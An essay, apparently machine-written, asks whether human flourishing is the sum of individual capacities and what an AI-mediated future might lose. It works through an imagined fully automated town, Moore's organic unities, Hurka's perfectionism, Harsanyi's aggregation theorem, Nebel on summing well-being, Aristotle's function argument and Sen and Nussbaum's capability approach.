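# Whether human flourishing is the sum of individual capacities, and what an AI-mediated future might lose

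## The question and the terms it needs

Human flourishing means living well as a human being, which includes what a person does and is as well as how she feels. Philosophers have argued since antiquity over what it consists of. One simple answer is that a person's flourishing is the sum of her capacities, meaning powers such as reasoning, remembering and caring, and that humanity's flourishing is the sum of its members' flourishing. Whether this answer is right now matters in practice, because artificial intelligence (AI) does much of what people once needed those capacities for. A future in which AI supplies or strengthens every human capacity loses nothing if both claims are right, but could lose something if either is wrong.

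In an imagined town of a few thousand people, some decades from now, AI systems and the machines they run do every task better than any resident could. They grow the food, set broken bones, teach the children, settle disputes and write the songs people want to hear. Everyone is healthy and sincerely reports being content. The residents have kept their skills because they practise for fun. A woman of forty can still cook, argue and nurse a fever as well as her grandmother could, and far better with a machine's help. Neighbours meet and get on, but nobody relies on anybody else. If one resident moved away, her friends would miss her company, but nothing anyone needs would go undone.

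Has the town lost anything?

The town's residents are not poor, sick or living in an illusion, so none of these easy answers explains what might be missing from their lives. The absence of illusion distinguishes the town from Robert Nozick's "experience machine", a device that gives a person whatever experiences she most values while she believes they are real life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives Nozick's reason for refusing to plug in, which is that people want to do certain things and to be a certain way. The residents actually do cook and argue, but nothing depends on whether they do.

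In *Grandeur of Humanity in the Age of AI*, a response to Leo XIV's 2026 encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas*, Case and VanderWeele argue that welfare systems alone will not ensure flourishing and that people also need meaningful work. They have in mind an economy that automates jobs and then gives people money instead. The town is a harder case for them because its residents have plenty to do, but nobody needs it done. A serious reply is that relying on others has mostly meant relying on whoever happened to be nearby, including a drunk uncle or the only doctor within fifty miles, and that the town's residents no longer burden one another or fear doing so. Anyone who thinks the town has lost something, even if the loss seems obvious, therefore needs to say what it was.

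In an AI-mediated future, people work, learn, and deal with institutions and one another largely through AI systems. The town is an extreme version of that future, and nobody lives in such a town yet. On the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The other models compared scored between about 18% and 21%. ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying, according to OpenAI figures reported in DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* in December 2026.

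### Flourishing, well-being and capacity

Well-being, a narrower idea than flourishing, is how good a life, or part of a life, is for the person who lives it. The Stanford entry gives the example of donating to charity, which may be morally good and good for the recipients, while it remains an open question whether it is good for the giver. Flourishing takes in more of what a person is and does, and writers who try to measure it tend to use several headings. VanderWeele, in *Can We Remain Human in the Age of AI?*, uses six: happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial resources. The town does very well on happiness, health and resources, and its relationships are pleasant but a little insubstantial. The question at issue is largely how it should score on meaning.

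There are three standard families of theories of well-being. Hedonism holds that a person's well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theories hold that it consists in getting what she wants, even if she never finds out that she got it. Objective list theories hold that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for her in themselves, not merely because they please her or satisfy her desires.

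These theories differ on whether the town's residents have lost anything. A hedonist finds no loss if life there feels at least as good as it did before. For a desire theorist, residents who want others to need them have lost something, however cheerful they are. If they have stopped wanting this, the theory implies no loss, which some will find too convenient. For an objective list theorist, the answer depends on what is on the list. Hooker (2015), in *The Elements of Well-Being*, defends a list of five items: pleasure, friendship, significant achievement, important knowledge and autonomy. Being needed is not on it, though one could try to count it as part of friendship or achievement.

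A list of this kind contains only things with final value, which are good for their own sake and not as a means. Hooker gives money, medicine and sleep as examples of things that are good merely as means. Much of the argument about the town depends on whether mutual reliance has final value or is only a means. If the baker mattered only because bread matters, the town has improved on her. If it was good in itself that she fed her neighbours and they counted on her, better bread does not make up for losing that, or at least does not replace it with the same kind of good.

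A capacity is a power that a person has whether or not she is using it. A sleeping pianist, for example, still has the capacity to play. The term is easily confused with "capability", which the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum use to mean a real opportunity to do or be something, which depends on circumstances as well as on the person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) gives the example of a woman who has the legal right to vote and whom nobody will stop, but who lives 200 kilometres from the nearest polling station and has no way of getting there. Her capacity for judgment may be intact, but she lacks the capability to vote.

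In the town, by contrast, the residents have kept the capacity to nurse the sick but lost nearly every opportunity to nurse somebody who needs it. A follower of Sen could therefore report a loss, if that opportunity is worth having, while a count of capacities would show none. The two-step answer leaves out how capacities relate to a life, including whether a capacity is worth much to a person who has no occasion to use it.

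### The two steps as a formula

Written out, the claim is

$$F = \sum_i \sum_k w_k \, c_{ik}$$

$F$ is the flourishing of humanity, and $c_{ik}$ is how much of capacity $k$ person $i$ has, such as how well she remembers. The weight $w_k$ is the amount that one unit of capacity $k$ adds to a life. The inner sum, over $k$, gives one person's flourishing, and the outer sum, over $i$, adds up everyone's flourishing to give humanity's. The weights don't depend on $i$, so a unit of memory adds the same amount to every life. Giving each person her own weights would change nothing below.

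It would be hard to find a philosopher who defends exactly this formula, but philosophers do hold views similar to each half of it. Utilitarianism, as the Stanford entry on well-being describes it, holds that morality requires only that people maximise total well-being, which is the outer sum applied to well-being. The closest view to the inner sum is Hooker's, that the elements of well-being are separable, so that each one benefits a person even if she has none of the others. He is arguing against Joseph Raz, for whom well-being consists in the successful pursuit of worthwhile goals, so that a pleasure that plays no part in a person's pursuits adds nothing to it. Hooker imagines Ajay, who discovers a drink he can savour each night before bed, and suggests that it makes Ajay's life go a little better even though it has nothing to do with his goals.

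Hooker's view differs from the formula in two ways. First, his elements are goods that a person has or achieves, such as a friendship, rather than capacities, such as the ability to make friends. Second, he thinks each element brings diminishing returns, so a person with many achievements and no friends would gain far more from one friend than from one more achievement. The formula can accommodate the second difference, because replacing $c_{ik}$ with a function of it that flattens out still gives a sum. It cannot accommodate the first without giving up the claim that capacities are the things to add.

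The weights also require an exchange rate between, for example, memory and tenderness. T.M. Scanlon doubted that anyone would ever produce a theory of how the different elements of a good life compare, because so much depends on context. But according to the Stanford entry, people make such comparisons anyway, as when someone weighs a well-paid job against living many miles from friends and family. This shows that people can compare packages of goods in a given situation, but fixed weights would have to hold for every life and every situation, which is much harder to establish.

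Suppose the formula is right anyway. If one person's capacity $c_{ik}$ rises by $\Delta$, then $F$ rises by $w_k \Delta$, regardless of where the increase came from, what the person's other capacities are like, or how other people are doing. As long as the weights are positive, strengthening a capacity can never be a loss, and replacing one with an equally good substitute leaves the total unchanged. For example, a man who sees well through spectacles sees well, and hardly anyone thinks he has lost something by wearing them. If an AI system remembers his appointments, drafts his letters and works out what his daughter is upset about, then under the formula he gains in the same way he did from spectacles.

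One could object that a machine's power does not belong to the person using it, so her $c_{ik}$ drops as soon as her own skill fades. But this objection corrects only the values entered into the formula, not the formula itself. VanderWeele's warning that people whose reasoning weakens are flourishing less also fits the formula, which already counts a falling capacity as a loss. Whether AI use does weaken people is an important empirical question, but it does not arise in the town, where residents have kept their skills. $F$ is therefore higher there than it has ever been, whoever is right about the spectacles. If the town still lacks something, measuring capacities better will not reveal it.

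### Where the sum can fail

The two steps are independent, as a simple example shows. Suppose a life involves only two capacities, reasoning and caring, with equal weights. A resident who scores 5 on each has a total of 10. If an AI tutor raises her reasoning to 9 while her caring falls to 2, her total rises to 11. But if the two capacities affect each other, so that her flourishing is their product, it falls from 25 to 18. The inner sum, across her capacities, then fails, but the outer sum, across people, still holds, so a thousand residents like her lose 7,000 in total.

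Now suppose each life's flourishing is the sum of its capacities. In one pair of people, both lives total 10, and in another, one totals 19 and the other 1. Adding the lives together gives 20 for each pair. Anyone who thinks the equal pair is doing better as a pair rejects measuring humanity's flourishing by adding up lives, but can consistently keep adding up capacities within each life.

The same worry can often be raised about either step, so people sometimes talk past one another. For example, someone might think it was good that the townspeople needed each other. If this was good for each of them, the problem is in the inner sum, because being needed is not a capacity a person has. The problem is in the outer sum if it was a good feature of the town beyond what it did for any resident. Those who hold that everything good is good because of what it does for individuals will accept only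 the first diagnosis.

People who feel that the sum leaves something out usually say that a human being, or a community, is "more than the sum of its parts". The United States Conference of Catholic Bishops' coverage of the encyclical, *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026), quotes a typical version: "human beings always transcend the sum of their achievements". This claim could mean several quite different things.

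It might mean that the value of a life depends on the same capacities but is not their sum, as in the example of the product. The philosopher G.E. Moore called such a whole an organic unity. Leo XIV seems to have something similar in mind when he compares a human life to an ecosystem, where one species can expand at the expense of the rest, and warns that intelligence, once people treat it as an absolute, overshadows affection, the will, commitment and relationships. A sum can account for part of this loss, since the other species shrink. The encyclical also contains the stronger claim that unchecked growth can itself impoverish, which no sum with positive weights allows. If value is a complicated function of people's capacities, though, an engineer can still try to learn the function and aim for the right mixture.

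Another view is that some goods belong to people together and not to any one of them. Leo XIV calls the common good a "plus" that adding up individual goods could not explain. In the same chapter he insists that individuals are what matter, and that social movements are worthless unless they lead to the flourishing of persons. So one can deny that humanity's good is a sum without believing that humanity is a separate being that flourishes in its own right. If the town has lost a good of this kind, improving the residents one at a time will not restore it, however well the engineer knows the function for a single life.

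"More than the sum" can also mean that a person has a worth that is not a quantity. Dignity, in this sense, is a worth that calls for respect and that nobody may trade against other values. For Leo XIV, it does not depend on a person's abilities, wealth or position, and no failure or humiliation can diminish it. If dignity does not rise with ability, a person does not lose it when a machine outperforms them. The town's residents then have as much of it as their grandparents had, and whatever the town has lost is something else. Dignity also bears on the formula. Suppose the town could exchange a frail resident, whose memory and reasoning are failing, for a newcomer who is more able in every respect. The exchange would raise $F$ whatever positive weights one chooses.

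## When the value of a whole is the sum of its parts

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G.E. Moore turned the suspicion that a life or a town is more than the sum of its parts into an exact principle. In its first chapter, *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, he warned against assuming that the value of a whole equals the sum of the values of its parts. A good thing combined with a neutral one may make a whole far better than the good thing alone, and two bad things may make a whole much worse than their combined badness. He was less sure that adding something bad could improve a whole, but thought it possible.

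Moore's example is a person's awareness of something beautiful. He thought a beautiful object that nobody perceives has little or no value. Awareness by itself isn't worth much either, since people are often aware of dull things and little good comes of it. But awareness of a beautiful thing is very valuable. The two small values don't add up to this large one, so Moore concluded that the rest belongs to the combination. He used the word "organic" only for wholes whose value differs in this way from the sum of their parts.

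Moore also distinguished a part of a valuable whole from a means to it. Losing a means takes away nothing of value if its effect still comes about, but losing a part destroys the whole, even if the part was worth nothing by itself. This gives a critic of the imagined town an option that the question about the baker left out. Being needed may have no value of its own. A valet is needed if his master cannot dress himself, but few people would envy him. Being needed could still be an essential part of something good, such as a neighbourhood whose members look after one another, and that good would be lost entirely if machines took over the care. The critic would still have to show that such a neighbourhood is as valuable as they claim, and Moore's principle doesn't help with this.

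### Pleasure at another's pain

Suppose Mary breaks her wrist and John enjoys the fact. If John's pleasure, taken by itself, has a value of +5 and Mary's pain has a value of −5, they add up to zero. By simple addition, then, the scene is no worse than if Mary had not been hurt and John had felt nothing. Hardly anyone believes that, and most people would say that John's enjoyment makes things worse. Hurka (1998), in *Two Kinds of Organic Unity*, distinguishes two ways of reaching this answer.

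On the holistic reading, which was Moore's own, the parts keep their values and the combination has a further value. If the further value of John's enjoying Mary's pain is −8, the total is 5 − 5 − 8 = −8. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) explains, Moore called the further value the situation's value "as a whole" and the total its value "on the whole".

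On the conditional reading, which the philosopher Christine Korsgaard has defended, a thing's value can change with its surroundings. John's pleasure is worth −3 here, rather than +5, because it is pleasure at somebody's pain. The parts then add up to −8 (−3 − 5) without any extra value.

Hurka shows that the two readings can always agree on the total. If the parts have values $a$ and $b$ by themselves, and the combination has an extra value $c$, then

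$$a + b + c = (a + c) + b$$

The left side is the holistic total. The right side is the conditional total, which counts the extra value as part of the value of one of the parts, as when John's +5 became −3. The two totals are equal, so we can't tell which reading is correct by judging how good or bad a situation is overall.

The two readings can still differ in how well they explain a judgment. Moore thought that when a vicious person suffers deserved punishment, the vice and the pain are each bad, but their combination is good enough to make things better than vice without pain. On the conditional reading, the pain itself would turn from bad to good, and a decent onlooker should simply be pleased by it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that this is implausible, because the fitting response mixes satisfaction that justice is being done with pain at how it is done. The holistic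 reading explains this mixture. The conditional reading seems to do better with John, since it is hard to find anything good in his gloating that would need outweighing.

Hurka argues against the conditional reading even there. *The Unusual Logic of Hurka's Recursive Account* (Hiller 2012) sets out his argument and rejects it. If pleasure is good unless it is pleasure in something evil, we need a list of evils before we can say which pleasures are good. But the list includes envy, which is pain at something good, such as another person's pleasure, so we can't finish it without already knowing which pleasures are good. Hiller avoids the circle by starting with pleasures that are not about anyone's pleasure or pain, such as the taste of chocolate, and working up from those. This solution looks sound, and it leaves both readings tenable.

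Hurka's result is awkward for both sides of the argument about flourishing. Recall the resident whose flourishing was the product of her reasoning, $r$, and her caring, $c$. That looked like a clear case of a life that is not a sum. But

$$r \times c = \left(\tfrac{c}{2}\right) r + \left(\tfrac{r}{2}\right) c$$

which is a sum of weighted capacities, with each weight equal to half of the other capacity. When her reasoning is 9 and her caring is 2, the weights are 1 and 4.5, and the sum is 9 + 9 = 18, as before. Anyone who lets the weights vary can therefore present almost any view of flourishing as summation. The price is high, though. Once a weight may depend on the rest of the life, including on whether anybody needs the capacity, a rise in every capacity no longer guarantees a rise in the total.

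### What a believer in sums has to give up

In *Two Kinds of Holism about Values*, Campbell Brown (2007) defines two conditions. Additivism is the view that the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts. Invariabilism is the view that a thing has the same value wherever it occurs. Together they imply atomism, the view that one can value the parts separately and add up those values to get the value of any whole they form. Atomism gives John and Mary a total of zero, which Brown calls absurd, so at least one of the two conditions must be false.

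Moore gave up additivism. He thought that a thing's value in itself depends only on what the thing is like internally, so the value of John's pleasure could not change because of Mary. In *Are there organic unities?*, Jonathan Dancy (2003) gives up invariabilism, using an essential link between values and reasons to argue that even the value a thing has in itself can vary with context. Fletcher (2010), in *Brown and Moore's Value Invariabilism vs Dancy's Variabilism*, points out that Dancy rejects additivism too, because he allows a part to contribute less to a whole than the value it has there.

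Brown prefers Moore's position because it is more economical. He argues that if John's pleasure has one value alone and another as part of a whole, the second value is unnecessary, since we need only the value of each thing considered as a whole. Fletcher replies with the example of a man who is pleased because he believes a colleague admires him. His pleasure seems better if she does admire him than if she loathes him. Dancy can give the same pleasure a different value in each case, say +5 and −5. Moore has to evaluate two larger objects, pleasure-with-admiration and pleasure-with-loathing, and another for every further attitude the colleague might have. Neither position is more economical, which is roughly what Hurka's result would lead one to expect.

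The formula for human flourishing is atomist because it gives each capacity a fixed weight. If atomism is false in general, the formula could still hold for capacities as a special case, but only if no capacity ever affects the value of another. Its defenders need to argue that this is true.

### Whether organic unities exist

All this assumes that John's being pleased at Mary's pain is an organic unity, which Zimmerman (2015) doubts in *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities*. He sets the value of this state at −10 and supposes that John's being pleased is in itself worth +5. Moore would assign the remaining −15 to the whole, but Zimmerman suspects that it belongs to an overlooked part. One candidate is the pain John has in mind, which would have to count even if Mary is well and John only imagines that she is hurt. Another is John's having an inappropriate emotion.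 If either is worth −15, the value of the whole is the sum of the values of its parts.

Zimmerman prefers a solution that doesn't require hidden parts. In his view, the state of John's being pleased, with nothing said about what pleases him, has no value at all, not even a neutral one, because the description fits delight at a friend's recovery as well as it fits gloating. John's gloating then contains no good part, so there is no lost goodness to explain. Noah Lemos, who defends organic unities, objected that it is surely better for John to be pleased than for Jane to be in pain, even if we know nothing else about either. Zimmerman answers that we prefer the first because of the fuller states that must lie behind each description. The answer is consistent, though some will feel that it denies the goodness of pleasure on a technicality.

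Compassion is a harder case for Zimmerman. When Jane is pained by Mary's pain, her suffering really does seem bad, while her compassion seems good, or at least less bad than suffering alone. Zimmerman accepts this for the sake of argument and suggests that the appropriateness of her response is a further part, whose value offsets the suffering. He admits he has no argument that the two balance in the right way, but knows of no good argument that they don't. He concludes that it remains open whether there are any organic unities, and he is not sure that much depends on it, because people on both sides usually agree about how good the wholes are.

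Hurka himself has since offered an additive explanation of one well-known family of supposed unities. Derek Parfit suggested that neither knowledge nor pleasure may be worth much to a person on its own, while having knowledge and strongly wanting it is worth a great deal. In *On 'Hybrid' Theories of Personal Good*, Hurka (2019) imagines someone who reads poetry without enjoying it while enjoying a piece of chocolate. She has an excellent activity and a pleasure at the same time, but the combination has no special value. She lacks pleasure in the poetry, which would fit its object. Hurka argues that once this fit counts as good in its own right, the value of the combination may be just the sum of the values of its parts.

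In *Is value additive?*, Schwarz proposes that, in general, when values seem not to add up, somebody has left something off the list of what matters. He likes cycling and he likes music, but he dislikes cycling to music because he can't concentrate on either, so concentration belongs on the list too. His test for a complete list is separability, which requires that replacing one item with another change the overall value in the same direction whatever the other items are. If it doesn't, the list is incomplete. Schwarz admits that his hypothesis is compatible with any verdict on complete situations, since in the worst case one can list each complete situation as a single item. A philosopher commenting on his post added that separability yields a sum only if the possible values don't have awkward gaps, which they might.

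This defence of addition is easy to apply to the town. If we add "being needed" to the list, flourishing is again the sum of the items on it, but it is no longer a sum of capacities.

*The Significance of Value Additivity* (Brown 2020) explains why additivity is so easy to defend. Suppose the value of "X and Y" were always the value of X plus the value of Y. Then "X and X" would be worth twice as much as X. But "X and X" just is X, so X would have to be worth nothing, and so would everything else. The mistake is to count the overlap between X and Y more than once. Once Brown corrects this, the rule fits almost any ranking of complete situations, including the view often credited to Kant that happiness is good in the virtuous and bad in the vicious. On Brown's account, additivity matters only where the parts can exist by themselves. A pedal can exist without a bicycle, but nothing can be red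 without being some particular shade of red. Capacities seem more like redness, since nobody has a memory and nothing else. People are more like pedals, so the claim that value adds up across people is a substantive one that could be wrong, and it needs an argument.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi published the best such argument in 1955. He considered a fixed group of people facing a choice among options, some of them gambles, and made three assumptions.

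1. Each person's ranking of the options follows expected utility theory. This means that one can score outcomes with numbers, called utilities, so that a gamble is worth the average of its possible scores, weighted by how likely each is.
2. The overall ranking, from the point of view of the group, follows expected utility theory too.
3. If two options are equally good for every person, they are equally good overall.

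From these he proved that overall value is a weighted sum of individual utilities (give or take a constant):

$$V = \sum_i a_i u_i$$

Here $u_i$ is person $i$'s utility and $a_i$ is her weight. The weights are positive if we also assume that an option is better overall when it is better for someone and worse for nobody. They are equal if everyone's utilities are on a common scale and it doesn't matter which person has which utility.

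The two pairs of lives from the earlier example show how the proof works. Ann and Bob are both at 10 in the equal pair, while in the unequal pair one is at 19 and the other at 1. Suppose a coin toss decides who gets the 19. Each of them faces an even chance of 19 or 1, which averages 10, so for each the toss is as good as a sure 10. By the third assumption, the toss is as good overall as the equal pair. By the second, the toss is worth the average of its two possible results. Those results differ only in who gets the 19, so they are equally good, and each is as good as the toss. The unequal pair is therefore as good as the equal one.

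The theorem impresses people because it derives addition without assuming it. Someone who thinks the equal pair is better has to say which assumption is false. She could reject the second. Suppose Ann and Bob both need one indivisible dose of medicine, and it would be equally good for either to have it. The second assumption then implies that tossing a coin is no better than giving the dose to Ann, but many people think the toss is fairer and therefore better. She could also accept the third assumption for certainties and reject it for gambles, because Ann and Bob have equal prospects before the toss, but one of them will end up far worse off than the other however it lands. People who believe a community can have goods beyond what its members get will reject the third assumption outright. McNaughton and Rawling (2008), in *Benefits, Holism, and the Aggregation of Value*, come close to this.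 They think we can work out how good a situation is by adding up its parts, provided we value each part in its context, but deny that the total has to equal the sum of the benefits people get from it. If it did, they argue, one could not raise a concern about how benefits are distributed.

Amartya Sen and the economist John Weymark accept the mathematics but dispute what the theorem is about. Harsanyi defined utilities as whatever numbers correctly represent how a person ranks gambles, and it doesn't follow that those numbers measure how well off the person is. Suppose well-being comes in amounts, and that Ann and Bob are cautious, so that each one's utility is the square root of his or her well-being. Then utilities of 10 and 10 represent 100 units of well-being each, or 200 in total. Utilities of 19 and 1 represent 361 and 1, or 362 in total. Harsanyi's sum ranks the two pairs as equal,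 although one contains nearly twice as much well-being as the other. So he showed that outcomes should be ranked by a sum, but not necessarily a sum of well-being.

The philosopher John Broome argues that a person's good is an arithmetic quantity and that total utility measures the total of people's good. Nebel, in *The Sum of Well-Being*, thinks more is needed. Ranking people by the logarithms of their heights gives the right order, in inches or in metres, but it doesn't follow that anybody has such a thing as the logarithm of her height. The dispute may not matter for choosing between outcomes, provided everyone already agrees on the utilities, but it does matter for the claim that humanity's flourishing is the sum of its members' flourishing, because that claim is about what the total consists of.

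### What it takes to add lives together

Nebel asks whether well-being is something people can add up at all. Some measurements can't be added. The Mohs scale only ranks minerals by hardness, so although gypsum is 2, topaz is 8 and diamond is 10, diamond's hardness is not the sum of the other two. Equal intervals on the Celsius scale stand for equal differences in temperature, but two rooms at 2 degrees do not have a combined temperature of 4 degrees. Zero on that scale is the freezing point of water, chosen for convenience, not an absence of temperature. Adding amounts requires a ratio scale, such as grams, on which zero means none of the quantity being measured.

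The choice of zero hardly matters for a fixed group, since moving it changes every total by the same amount. It matters when the numbers of people differ. Two people at 10 have a total of 20, and three people at 6 have a total of 18. If the zero moves so that everyone scores 5 more, the totals become 30 and 33. The larger group now has the higher total, though nobody's life has changed. Anyone who picks a level as zero would also have to show that a life at that level contains no well-being, and say what that means.

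Physical measurement has a standard method for finding such a scale, called extensive measurement. It uses a collection of objects, such as rods, and an operation for combining them, such as laying two rods end to end to make a longer one. The method works if five axioms hold.

- Transitivity: if rod *a* matches or exceeds rod *b* in length, and *b* matches or exceeds *c*, then *a* matches or exceeds *c*.
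- Completeness: of any two rods, one is at least as long as the other.
- Weak associativity: joining *a* to the combination of *b* and *c* gives the same length as joining the combination of *a* and *b* to *c*.
- Independence: *a* is at least as long as *b* exactly when *a* joined to *c* is at least as long as *b* joined to *c*, whichever end *c* goes on.
- The Archimedean axiom: no rod is infinitely longer than another, so even a tiny difference between two rods, repeated often enough, will exceed any other difference.

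If all five hold, and only then, one can assign each rod a number so that longer rods get higher numbers and

$$u(a \circ b) = u(a) + u(b)$$

where $a \circ b$ is the two rods joined. Any other set of numbers that works is the same set multiplied by a constant, as with inches and centimetres. Nobody has to choose the zero, because it belongs to whatever makes no difference when joined to something else. To add well-being in this way, one needs a natural method of joining lives, or pieces of lives, that obeys the same axioms. Nebel tries four.

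The simplest way to add one person's well-being to another's is to join stretches of life end to end. Your well-being plus mine is then the value of a single long life with one stretch as good as yours and one as good as mine. This assumes that the order of good and bad times never matters, which many people reject. The Archimedean axiom also implies that for any wonderful life, however long, a long enough run of barely worthwhile moments would be better.

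Another method is to combine whole lives into populations, but anyone using it must say what grows when populations combine. If it is how good the population is, the axioms hold only if the best population is always the one with the greatest total, which egalitarians deny. They reject independence, because adding the same third group to two populations can create inequality in one and not in the other. If it is the amount of well-being a population contains, the method assumes what it was meant to establish, that well-being adds up across people. Some quantities, such as density, don't add up when objects are combined. If it is how good things are for the people in the population, the axioms fail. When everyone in a small group is better off than everyone in a huge one, it seems natural to say that things are better for the small group, but the huge group would always have the higher total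 if it had enough people.

Nebel next tries imagining one person who lives all the lives in turn, with no memory of the earlier ones. The total is then still good for somebody. But this requires that a person could survive as Britney Spears and then as Napoleon, which some theories of personal identity rule out. It also implies that each repetition of a good life makes things better for the person living it, though she can think her life good and not want it again. Order is again a problem, because it seems worse to devote one life to justice and then return as the villain who undoes that work than to be the villain first and spend the next life making amends.

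All three methods assume that a life has the same value whatever other lives surround it. But how well a woman's life goes may depend on whether she loved and helped the people around her, or on what became of a project she shared with other generations. If being needed by one's neighbours is part of living well, none of these methods can add up the value of the lives in the town.

Nebel's last method is designed to allow for this. It starts from the basic facts that are good or bad for a person, which can include facts about her relations to others or about the shape of her life. Joining two such facts may create a new one with a value of its own, as in Moore's unities. Nebel therefore replaces them with equally good facts that don't interact, and joins those. This method assumes that for any collection of such facts, about any number of people, there is a set of equally good, non-interacting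 facts about some single person. That is a strong assumption, especially if the most important goods in a life are themselves unities. Someone who thinks that goodness for a person belongs only to complete states of the world could not use the method, since two different complete states can't both obtain.

Nebel criticizes philosophers for routinely assuming that there is a sum of well-being without asking what would have to be true for there to be one. He does not conclude that there is no such sum. He says he is unsure whether the commitments are worth accepting, and that they fit easily with some theories of well-being. A hedonist who thinks only the amount of pleasure matters, for example, could accept the first method unchanged.

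Nebel also explains what follows if well-being has no true zero. Suppose it can be measured only on a scale like Celsius, where the zero is arbitrary, and that rankings of populations must not depend on where the zero is put. Then, on modest further assumptions, adding people is an improvement exactly when they are better off than the existing average. In a world where everyone is in torment, it would be good to create more people in slightly milder torment. Nebel finds this unacceptable, and so do most people who consider it. To avoid it, one must either find a true zero for well-being or let the ranking of populations depend on more than the scale can measure. The choice affects ordinary comparisons too. If the town has one more resident than in the grandparents' day, nobody can say that its total well-being has risen without knowing where zero is.

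## How capacities relate to a flourishing life

Adding lives together requires a number for each life, and the formula gets that number by counting the person's capacities. Aristotle rejected this way of judging a life more than two thousand years ago. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he argued that the highest human good consists in using one's powers well over a whole life, and that a person can have those powers and still live a life nobody would want. English translations usually call this good "happiness", but "flourishing" is at least as close, since Aristotle reports that people take it to mean living well and doing well.

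### Having a capacity and using it

Aristotle reaches his view of the human good by asking what human beings are for. Boise State University's *The Function Argument* (2021) sets out his reasoning premise by premise. If something has a function, its good depends on that function, as a flute-player's good lies in playing the flute. Carpenters and tanners have functions, and so do eyes, hands and feet, so it would be absurd if human beings, who practise those crafts and consist of those organs, had none. Aristotle then looks for something peculiar to humans. Plants also live and grow, and horses and oxen also perceive, which leaves the active life of reason. A good lyre-player is one who plays well, so the human good is rational activity done well, or "in accordance with virtue", where virtue covers any excellence of mind or character.

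Several of these steps are weak. A carpenter has a function because people want tables, and an eye has one because it serves a body. Neither fact gives much reason to think that a whole person has a function. The search for something unique to humans is weaker still. Only humans forge banknotes, and forgery is no part of a good life. Geometry would be just as worth a person's time if other animals could do it, and it is no less worthwhile because machines already do it better than we do.

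Aristotle's distinction between having a capacity and using it holds despite these objections. He says a person could have every virtue while asleep or through a lifetime of doing nothing, and only someone "maintaining a thesis at all costs" would call that person happy. He compares this to the Olympic Games, where the crown goes to competitors rather than to the strongest and most beautiful people present.

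Under the formula, a woman who never wakes scores as high as her equally gifted twin who is awake. A defender can fix this by letting $c_{ik}$ stand for how much and how well person $i$ uses capacity $k$. This improves the formula, but it is still a sum, and Aristotle would have rejected it too. He says happiness is the most desirable thing of all "without being counted as one good thing among others", because otherwise adding even the smallest good to it would produce something more desirable. Scholars disagree about whether he means that happiness already includes every good worth having or that it is a single supreme activity, but neither reading makes it a running total. He also thinks that small pieces of luck, good or bad, make no decisive difference to a life, while disasters like those of King Priam, who prospered until old age and then ended wretchedly, can ruin one. A sum with positive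 weights, by contrast, changes with every gain or loss, however small.

The residents of the imagined town use some of their capacities, since they cook and argue for fun. But other capacities can be used only when circumstances call for them. Aristotle says that it is hard or impossible to do noble acts without the proper equipment, such as friends and money. He might have added people in need, since a resident with a nurse's patience but no one to care for is more like a strong man watching the Games than like a competitor.

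### Hurka's perfectionism

Thomas Hurka's perfectionism, set out in his book *Perfectionism* (1993), is the modern theory closest to the idea that flourishing is the sum of individual capacities. Perfectionism in this sense holds that human nature involves a set of capacities, and that developing and exercising them is good for humans. Gilabert notes in *Perfectionism and Dignity* that Hurka includes certain physical capacities, theoretical rationality and practical rationality. These are, roughly, a working body, knowledge, and the ability to form plans and carry them out. Hurka values the physical capacities less than the other two, which he treats as roughly equal. He also grades how well people use their reason. A belief or an aim is worth more if it covers more of the world and if other beliefs or aims depend on it, so understanding why there are tides is worth more than memorising a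 tide table.

His theory looks even more like the formula when it is applied across people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) describes it as requiring everyone to pursue the greatest development of all human beings at all times, and to give other people's development the same weight as their own.

Within a life, however, Hurka defends what he calls a balancing view, on which an extra unit of one good is worth more, relative to another, the less of it a person already has. The goods therefore have no fixed weights. Economists draw such preferences as a curve joining combinations that are equally good. On one simple curve, knowledge multiplied by achievement always comes to 16. A scholar with 8 units of knowledge and 2 of achievement could give up about 2.7 units of knowledge for one more unit of achievement and be no worse off.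 Someone with 4 of each could give up only 0.8 units of knowledge for the same gain.

Hurka argues, in *The Well-Rounded Life* and elsewhere, that valuing balance doesn't mean recommending dabbling, because balance is an ideal only when other things are equal, and they rarely are. Seeking balance sometimes helps a person's pursuits and sometimes hinders them. Weighing both effects, he concludes that most people do best with moderate specialisation. That conclusion depends partly on how hard it is to get good at a second thing, so a tireless private tutor could shift it towards breadth without any change in the theory.

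Hurka admits that balancing has limits. If pleasure and knowledge are both on the list, a life with immense pleasure and no knowledge could still, in theory, count as ideal. There is also an older worry about whether human nature can play the role perfectionists give it. The Stanford entry reports doubts that any account of human nature both gives plausible results and explains them. Digestion is as natural to us as reasoning, but nobody thinks excellent digestion makes a life great. If the theorist leaves digestion out because reasoning is more worthwhile, then that judgment explains the list, rather than human nature.

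### What a person is able to do and be

Sen and Nussbaum start from a different problem, how to compare people's lives when making policy. Income is a poor guide because people differ in what they can do with it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* gives the examples of a pregnant woman, who needs more nutrition than others to be equally healthy, and a person with a physical disability, who may need special equipment to get around. Reported satisfaction is also a poor guide, since people in harsh circumstances often stop wanting what they can't expect to get.

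Sen distinguishes functionings, the things a person actually does or is, such as being well nourished, from capability, the range of combinations of functionings open to her. Nussbaum (2011), in *Creating Capabilities*, repeats his example of two people who aren't eating, one because he is starving and the other because he is fasting. Their nutritional functioning is the same, but the person fasting could eat, so measuring only nourishment would miss the most important difference between them.

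A capacity, as this section uses the word, is close to what Nussbaum calls an "internal capability", a trained or developed ability such as skill in sewing or in political argument. A "combined capability" is that ability together with circumstances in which the person can use it, which the woman living far from a polling station lacked. Nussbaum says the line between the two isn't sharp, because people usually acquire an ability by using it and may lose it if they have no chance to use it.

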